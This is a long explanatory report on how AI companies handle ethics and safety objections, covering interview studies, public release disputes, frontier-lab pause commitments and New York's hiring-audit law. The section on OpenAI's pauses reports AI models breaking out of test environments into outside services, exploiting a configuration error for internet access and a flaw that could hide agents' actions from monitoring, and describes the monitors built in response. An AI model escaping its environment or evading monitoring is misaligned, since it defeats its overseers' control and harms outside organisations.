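The widest overview, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), reviews 161 studies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, ran keyword searches in four computer science databases, and read through the first 300 results of each query in broader databases such as PubMed. They then followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed papers published up to August 2025 in which researchers studied people who work on AI in industry, and excluded papers that only presented a new tool.

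| Method | Papers using it | Average participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people as they work) | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Some papers used more than one method. Most of this evidence consists of what people say about their own work.

The older papers describe fairness testing as improvised. Developers tested a product after a public complaint, or because one colleague kept pushing for it, and some found biases by accident. Papers published since 2023 more often describe dedicated jobs, regular in-house tests that start earlier in a project, and standard documentation. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

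Part of this change could be due to the older and newer papers mostly covering different people. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023, when they reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but it doesn't show that their products became fairer.

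More than 120 of the 161 papers, or about three-quarters, report that companies put other work ahead of AI ethics, and the complaint still appears in papers from 2024 and 2025. Practitioners describe too few staff, too little time for a proper evaluation, and resistance from managers when a fix costs money or delays a launch. Start-ups find it even harder to make time for the work. More than 120 papers also report a lack of training. In one study, many developers ran all the fairness metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

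The figure of 120 is the number of papers that mention the problem, so it doesn't show how many companies have it. Several papers may cover the same large firms, and researchers who ask about obstacles will hear about them. Still, the complaint has not faded from the recent papers, which suggests that the new jobs and procedures have not solved the problem.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published papers that met their own criteria, so their account of progress deserves some caution. Their finding that companies give the work too few resources is less flattering to Microsoft, but it supports the case for more funding in their own field.

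### From volunteers to formal reviews

Three interview studies from between 2019 and 2023 show how responsible AI work developed. The earliest, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did the work in their own time, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. They said their companies acted mainly in response to bad press or pressure from regulators. They had to justify their work in measures such as clicks or revenue, and it was often unclear whose job it was to deal with a problem.

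The interviewees also said it helped to have reviews before a problem became public, support from the legal department, a way to take disputes to management, and freedom to shape their own roles. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model that was about to launch, and their company created a full-time team because of the results. When Rakova and colleagues presented early findings at a workshop, several groups of participants wanted a power to veto AI systems, with nobody able to overrule the veto.

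Their description of staffing is out of date, because many companies have since created dedicated jobs. Later research confirms their other main finding, that ordinary business measures leave little room for ethics work.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) asked why a company can have principles and an ethics team and still change little. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and interpreted the answers as evidence of decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does. In the sociological theory they used, an organisation under outside pressure adopts visible structures to look legitimate while its core business carries on much as before.

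Decoupling can take two forms. Suppose the maker of the applicant-ranking tool has a policy of testing every product for bias. Its engineers might never run the test, or they might run it, file the results and launch the tool unchanged. The second form is harder for an outsider to detect because the paperwork is complete.

Ali and colleagues' interviewees included a director at a large technology company who did not work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and that fairness problems rarely came up. Academics had several times publicly criticised algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. Replies from six personal contacts are weak evidence about the industry, but they fit the director's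 account.

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023. By then, some companies had compulsory release reviews with several checkpoints, but the researchers still found a wide gap between these practices and changes to products. They called the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release. In their account, ethics work succeeds when it meets a legal requirement, improves the product for many users or helps contain a public crisis. One manager told them there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it hurt the product and there was no apparent legal risk.

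This matters for equal treatment because a product often fails only a small group of people. Suppose the ranking tool misreads the CVs of applicants who went to special schools, and they make up 1% of all applicants. Correcting all these errors could decide whether those applicants get an interview, but it would raise the tool's overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a manager who watches only overall accuracy has little reason to delay a launch to fix them.

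More recent interviews suggest that small groups are still overlooked. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI at a large technology company that also employed the researchers. A safety analyst there said that tests focused on gender, race and religion but never on disability. When a researcher at the company suggested adding disability to a test plan, partner teams usually ignored or dropped the idea, sometimes citing a lack of resources.

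### Why a finding often fails to change the product

Suppose an ethics specialist finds that the ranking tool marks down applicants with career gaps. The interviews suggest several reasons why the company might still launch it unchanged.

Ethics specialists usually have no authority over the product. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measurement causes the product team little disruption, but a fix can remove a feature or delay a release. One applied scientist, brought in three months before a major launch, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Some interviewees thought it right that product managers should decide, because they also have to consider cost and usefulness. That argument is reasonable for ordinary trade-offs, but less convincing when the people who would bear the harm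 are job applicants, who have no say in the product.

Product teams also tend to consult the specialist late. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before launch. By then, collecting better data may take longer than the schedule allows, so the team looks for a fix it can add at the end, such as a filter. Ahlawat and colleagues heard about a company that added a list of blocked words before publicly demonstrating its new products, and the list broke other systems at the company. For the ranking tool, a late fix might be to warn recruiters about career gaps without changing the scores.

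The product manager can estimate the cost of a delay, say €200,000 in lost sales each month, but the specialist can say only that some capable applicants will probably lose a chance of a job, a loss that does not appear in the company's accounts. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had been an intern at a company whose income depended on keeping users engaged. His task was to show convincingly that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He never saw anyone produce such evidence while he was there. Teams also find it hard to prove that they have succeeded, because there is no record of the harms they prevent.

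If an ethics team and a product manager can't agree, the outcome may depend on one sympathetic executive, who can give the team money and staff and overrule the manager. Interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that particular leaders had helped them in these ways. But that support can disappear when the leader changes jobs or the company needs to cut costs. Several participants in the study lost their jobs before or after their interviews.

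Staff turnover then undoes what the team has built. The intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Moharana and colleagues heard similar accounts at their company. One manager had found an accessibility expert to help with a product, then lost that contact through a reorganisation and layoffs. A colleague with more than ten years at the company said that templates, which staff were supposed to use on their own, had replaced a central team of experts.

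These obstacles make one another worse. A specialist without authority needs good relationships to hear about products early, and each reorganisation breaks some of those relationships. The specialist then hears about the next product later, when fixes take more work and need stronger evidence to justify them.

### The personal cost of objecting

Because the work depends so much on persuasion, the person who objects to a launch takes a personal risk. Ali and colleagues found that companies were likely to judge employees by their contribution to business targets, and delaying a launch can make those targets harder to meet. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company left because he expected that he would have to act as a whistleblower, without any protection, if a serious problem surfaced close to a launch.

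Several interviewees said the pressure was greater for people from marginalised groups. One Black woman said those most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination, so they felt they had to speak up. She also described having to respond politely to hostile reactions. Deng and colleagues report that many later studies link burnout to understaffing, because a few people end up doing work well beyond their official jobs.

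This affects safety as well as the staff. If staff suffer for warning about problems, the company will receive fewer warnings, and its managers may take that as a sign that the products are fine.

### When teams do change a product

Interviewees also described successes. A member of one ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team had wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people could misuse them. The product team refused to limit one feature that it considered an important selling point, but it accepted the stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. The interviewee, as a member of the ethics team, had little reason to present a partial defeat as a success.

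Ethics teams have the most influence in a crisis. During elections or public unrest, companies worry more about their reputation, and product teams become more willing to accept changes. One engineer developed a way to distinguish between kinds of sensitive content during such periods, which later led to a broader project. Other staff gain influence by avoiding the subject of ethics. A doctoral student who had worked at several companies told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make better products".

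These cases show that ethics teams can have real influence. But influence that depends on crises and tactful phrasing doesn't reliably protect the public, so many interviewees wanted formal steps in the release process.

Formal steps help partly because product teams can no longer avoid the reviewers. At one company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, the review was optional at first, and staff had to chase product teams to join. It later became compulsory, with leadership's support. Teams that expect a review have a reason to think about possible harms in advance. They must also put their test results in writing, which lets others check them. Some interviewees described senior leaders who read this documentation closely and asked whether a team had picked only its best results.

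A formal rule can also change who has to persuade senior leaders. At the company that Moharana and colleagues studied, senior leaders must approve an exception for a product that doesn't meet the responsible AI guidelines. Under such a rule, the maker of the ranking tool would have to explain to an executive why it should launch despite the career-gap problem, whereas without the rule the specialist would have to explain why it should wait. The executive might make the same decision either way, but the rule requires somebody senior to take responsibility for a launch with a known problem.

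The rule works only if reviewers know when to apply it. Staff at that company said it was often unclear which disability-related problems should block a launch. One safety analyst said she flagged an issue if it looked "extra bad". A procedure also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the results. The applied scientist who heard that the findings would not matter worked at a company with clear AI ethics guidelines and a defined release process. Formal steps make it more likely that a problem reaches someone who can stop the launch, but that person still has to be willing to stop it.

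### How far the interview evidence goes

Interviews are useful for learning how a decision goes wrong. People at different companies, in different years, gave similar accounts of late reviews and missing authority, so these problems are very probably real and common. The interviews can't show how often an ethics team fails or how much harm its work prevents.

Ethics staff may blame product teams for failures that were partly their own, or take credit for changes that engineers would have made anyway. They also often don't know the outcome. Many of those who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues admitted they knew little about how product teams made their final decisions. The researchers deliberately left out legal and policy staff, and they did not interview product managers outside ethics work about the same disputes.

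People who agree to an interview may also differ from those who refuse. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results either way. Frustrated employees may be more willing to talk, but people may be legally unable to discuss the worst cases.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Europe. Everyone in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues worked in the United States, as did 21 of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed. Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the share of papers with American participants, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another, but only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia. Differences in working conditions could matter a great deal. One of the reviewed studies suggests that Germany's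 tradition of works councils, which represent employees inside a company, helped ethical frameworks take hold there, so reviewers may find it easier to object in Germany than in the United States.

The largest gap is in measurements of the products themselves. A useful study would record each problem reviewers found, the change they asked for and whether the product team made it, then compare how different groups of users fared before and after. Researchers could also compare similar products from just before and just after a company made its review compulsory. Ahlawat and colleagues propose the simpler measure of counting how often a company approves a product update that exceeds a set limit on bias. A company with automated fairness tests could probably calculate this from its existing records.

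It is also unclear how well the findings apply to the most advanced AI. Most of the 161 studies did not focus on generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Safety groups at such labs sometimes have powers that are set out more clearly in writing, but they work under intense pressure to launch before competitors, so their influence could be greater or smaller than these studies suggest.

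## Releases stopped, delayed or pushed through

Interviewees seldom name the product or the manager who overruled them. Some disputes have become public, though, with names, dates and a known outcome, so readers can compare an objector's formal power with what the company did.

### Features that companies withdrew

In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers software meant to read emotions from faces. The feature was part of Azure Face, a facial analysis service that other firms could build into their products. Existing customers had a year to stop using the feature. Natasha Crampton, who led the Office of Responsible AI, said experts inside and outside Microsoft had pointed to the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubted that inferences about emotion from faces held across regions and groups of people.

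These critics could cite Microsoft's internal standard, which required an AI system to be a valid solution to the problem it was meant to solve. The withdrawal probably cost Microsoft little, since the feature was a small part of a large cloud business and the company kept the technology for an app that helps blind people. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work took effect more than two and a half years after the withdrawal.

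Twitter's ethics team also got a feature removed. In 2020 users complained that the software that cropped photographs for previews seemed to prefer white faces. The team tested the software and reported in May 2021 that it differed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. Twitter began showing most photographs uncropped on phones. The change was easy to make, and the complaints had already embarrassed the company.

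### Objectors who were overruled or removed

In late 2020, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's research team on ethical AI. With colleagues, they had written a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google already used in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She said she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline.

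More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to doubt their place at the company. Mitchell searched her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Google changed how it handled sensitive departures but reinstated neither woman. The dispute was over research rather than a product launch, but it showed that the team had little independence, because managers controlled even what it could publish.

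Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an outside ethics board that could only advise. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that the company would develop such drones to stop attacks on schools. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Smith paused the project within days amid heavy public criticism, saying he had meant to start a discussion, but nine of the twelve board members resigned.

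In 2019, Axon had followed the same board's advice not to put facial recognition in its body cameras. But in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Axon described the test as early-stage research.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could copy living artists' styles and reduce their income. The news outlet Platformer reported in 2023 that the team had proposed blocking the names of living artists, and that Microsoft had launched the tool in test countries without adopting the team's proposals. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made smaller changes than the team wanted. Platformer also obtained a recording of a manager telling the team that top executives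 were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

### Teams that companies closed

| Company and date | What changed | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, September 2022 | Disbanded its Responsible Innovation team | Most of the staff would do similar work elsewhere |
| Twitter, November 2022 | Dismissed nearly all of its ethics team, along with about half of all staff | It was losing more than $4 million a day |
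| Microsoft, March 2023 | Closed Ethics and Society | It had added responsible AI staff in other groups |
| Meta, November 2023 | Split up its Responsible AI team | Most members would work on generative AI products |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Dissolved its Superalignment team | It would spread the work across its research groups |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | Dissolved its AGI Readiness team | Other teams would take over the work |

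Closing a team doesn't always end its work. When Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, it kept its Office of Responsible AI, and Meta's specialists could continue their work inside product groups. But Ethics and Society had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven before the closure.

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how to control AI more capable than people. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but the team had no way to enforce the promise. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

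In May 2025 NPR, the US public broadcaster, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and the conditions for launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complex issues. That could free reviewers for hard cases, but the software, like Microsoft's at intake, depends on what the product team reports.

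### Safety promises that companies changed

The most explicit promises to stop work concern frontier models. Companies wrote these promises themselves and have also rewritten them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which capabilities require safeguards before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework and removed persuasion from the dangers it covers. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad it had updated the framework at all. dig.watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that the new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protection.

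In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one careful company could leave the most capable models to less careful ones. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to stop provides little assurance if the company withdraws it when stopping becomes difficult.

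In August, when OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic said its commitment to safe scaling had not changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, so its guardrails had not always worked.

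### Two models held back for their hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The company gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. No public objection forced this decision. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Anthropic gave up some sales, but the restriction also advertised the model's power. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

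OpenAI faced a similar decision over its model Astra. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded testing and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The framework supported these steps because it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

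By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet that level. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI, defines the level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September demand was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The written threshold changed how OpenAI handled and released the model, but delayed the release by only a few weeks.

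### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused internal use of another model that summer, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff trying out the model, which was trained for long tasks, had seen new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures.

A larger pause came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and entered Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI first stopped running models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined the workloads one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest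 planned run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August.

The pause came with a new procedure for stopping work. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or word fragment, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

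OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, and said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to research. Before July, it had concentrated this monitoring on the training runs it considered most dangerous and had not applied it to every run that used tools.

The August measures did not prevent another failure. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public learned of the pause hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In a statement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company said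 it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Before that, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters noted that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

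During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be modelled on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which argue in detail from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this an aspiration it was still working towards. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release to customers. The first review closes an important gap, although OpenAI still decides whether its own model passes.

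### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher with no formal power over releases, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on the early training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes his public statement, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself.

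Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that Hubinger considered current models low-risk but put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. These were his personal views, and they did not stop Anthropic's work.

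Coxon's resignation may still have had some influence. It brought the subject to lawmakers' attention, and on 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Siddiqui reported that Altman had also talked to staff at a meeting about a joint voluntary pause with rival labs. There were other pressures, including the summer's security incidents and a July letter from more than a thousand employees of AI companies calling for slower development.

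David Robinson's resignation concerned the release procedure more directly. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he wants the rigour of a nuclear plant. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable.

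OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. Its two pauses support that reply, but they also fit Robinson's description, because each followed a failure. Someone who writes a launch report can record a risk but cannot delay the launch, because OpenAI's framework leaves that decision to the leadership.

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual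 property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's inbox. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to disconnect it.

OpenAI said all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators. In an internal memo it shared with NPR, the company said it did not dismiss employees for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued access for outside evaluators and an open culture of discussion.

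Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence, and the same was true of Google's dismissal of Mitchell. Companies need to protect confidential information, and safety researchers can break the rules. But their job involves handling sensitive material and talking to outsiders, so a company that wanted to remove a critic could easily find a plausible breach. An independent person with access to the files could settle such cases more reliably than people can from public statements. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers feared that the dismissals had already made their former colleagues less willing to speak up.

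### What best explains the outcomes

Executive support is consistent with every outcome, but this is almost true by definition, because executives made nearly all the decisions. Asking what influenced the executives is more useful.

| Case | Objectors' formal power | Public pressure beforehand | Likely cost of restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, emotion inference | Company standard | Some | Low | Withdrawn |
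| Microsoft, Bing Image Creator | Advice | Little | High | Launched; extent of changes disputed |
| Axon, armed drones | Advisory vote | Little before the announcement, strong after | Moderate | Announced, then paused |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Company policy | Little | High | Restricted; similar model released two months later |
| OpenAI, Astra | Company framework | Strong | High | Delayed by weeks |
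| OpenAI, September training | Company procedures | Strong | High | Paused, then resumed offline |

Commercial cost explains the decisions about ordinary products fairly well. Microsoft gave up a minor feature but launched an image generator while competing to get new models to customers. Cost explains the decisions about frontier models less well, since OpenAI paused work at considerable expense. But restraint can be cheaper once a danger is visible. A further breach could have cost OpenAI even more in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

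Public pressure works best while a company can still change its plan. It helped stop Axon's drone plan within days. At Google, the protests began after Gebru had gone, and reversing the decision would have required senior managers to admit they had been wrong about her.

The effect of written authority is harder to judge because none of these objectors had a veto that executives could not overrule. The nearest case is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft, its main investor, offered them jobs, and Altman was reinstated within five days. A later review found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, so the case does not test a safety veto, but it does show that legal power can fail when staff and the main investor oppose its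 use.

Written rules seem to have helped more modestly. Microsoft's standard and OpenAI's threshold were in place before the disputed decisions, so staff could point to a rule their leaders had already accepted, which probably made restraint easier. But leaders can also remove the rules they accept, as Anthropic's change in February shows.

The outcomes in these cases best fit a pattern in which companies held back when the danger was visible and their leaders thought they could do so without too much harm to the company. Formal power affected how quickly and consistently companies acted, but it did not make an unwilling company stop.

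### Why the cases do not give a success rate

Counting these cases would not show how often ethics teams succeed. Suppose reviewers object strongly to 100 products in a year, and the companies accept 80 of the objections and overrule 20. An accepted objection rarely makes news, because the product changes or never appears. If reporters hear about five of the overruled objections and one of the accepted ones, companies will appear to have overruled 83% of objections, when they overruled 20%.

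Public cases can also understate how often companies overrule their staff. Companies tend to announce their own restraint, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and confidentiality agreements can keep overruled staff quiet. If the companies publicised ten of the 80 accepted objections and only one overruled objection leaked, the apparent rate of overruling would be 9%. Large American companies also attract far more reporters than the small software firm that sells a ranking tool, where a specialist may be overruled on the same issue without anyone outside hearing of it.

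## Whether required audits and assessments reduce harm

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so no provider has yet had to complete a conformity assessment for a hiring tool, and nobody could have measured whether these assessments protect applicants. The closest evidence comes from other laws that require companies to test, document or certify their products, from a city that tested its own AI before the Act existed, and from outside assessments of frontier AI labs.

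Requiring a company to assess a product can produce paperwork, change the product or reduce harm. The interviews with ethics staff showed that a company can complete the paperwork without changing the product. Changing the product may also help nobody, for instance if the maker of the ranking tool removes a data source that had not affected the scores.

### What a good test would measure

Incident counts are easy to collect but can mislead, because a new reporting duty makes recorded incidents rise even if actual harm falls. Differences in error rates between groups are a better measure. For example, researchers could compare how often hiring tools reject suitable women and suitable men. They could also count how many tools providers changed or withdrew because of an assessment.

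Researchers need a comparison as well, since hiring tools may improve for reasons unrelated to the Act. The exemption for designs already on sale in December 2027 supplies one. Suppose that in 2027 the tools reject suitable women more often than suitable men by 10 percentage points. By 2029, the gap is 8 points among vendors still selling exempt designs and 5 points among vendors whose new designs must comply. The estimated effect of the Act is then:

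(10 − 5) − (10 − 8) = 3 percentage points

This estimate would be too high if the more careful vendors were also the ones that redesigned their tools early. It also depends on somebody testing the tools in 2027, before the rules start.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent for the ranking tool. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's pass rate divided by the pass rate of the group that passes most often.

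For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether its use meets any of these conditions. Two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or didn't need one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law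 did not apply to them.

The published results may also overrepresent favourable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, yet people in the audit industry told interviewers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The clients' lawyers may have had good reason to advise this, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day is $547,500 a year for one violation, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit for much more.

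*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a later and larger collection, with less favourable results. It covered 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

The larger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool passes *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true pass rate could be anywhere between two limits:

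s/(n + x) ≤ pass rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose a tool passes 60% of men and 48 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.80, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the women's pass rate could be anywhere from 32% (48/150, if none of the 50 passed) to 65% (98/150, if all did), giving a ratio between 0.53 and 1.09. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

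Some audits provided almost no information about real hiring. A few used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

The city did little to correct this. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*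 reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, add that the agency fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it would have little evidence either way because it seldom looks for violations. Enforcement may now become stricter, because the agency has a new commissioner and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities.

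The law did change how some employers hire. One told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others had also stopped using them. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair the recruiters who replaced the tools are, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters. Researchers also can't easily tell whether the remaining tools improved, because only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, and many lacked details, such as a version number, that would show whether the tool had changed. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

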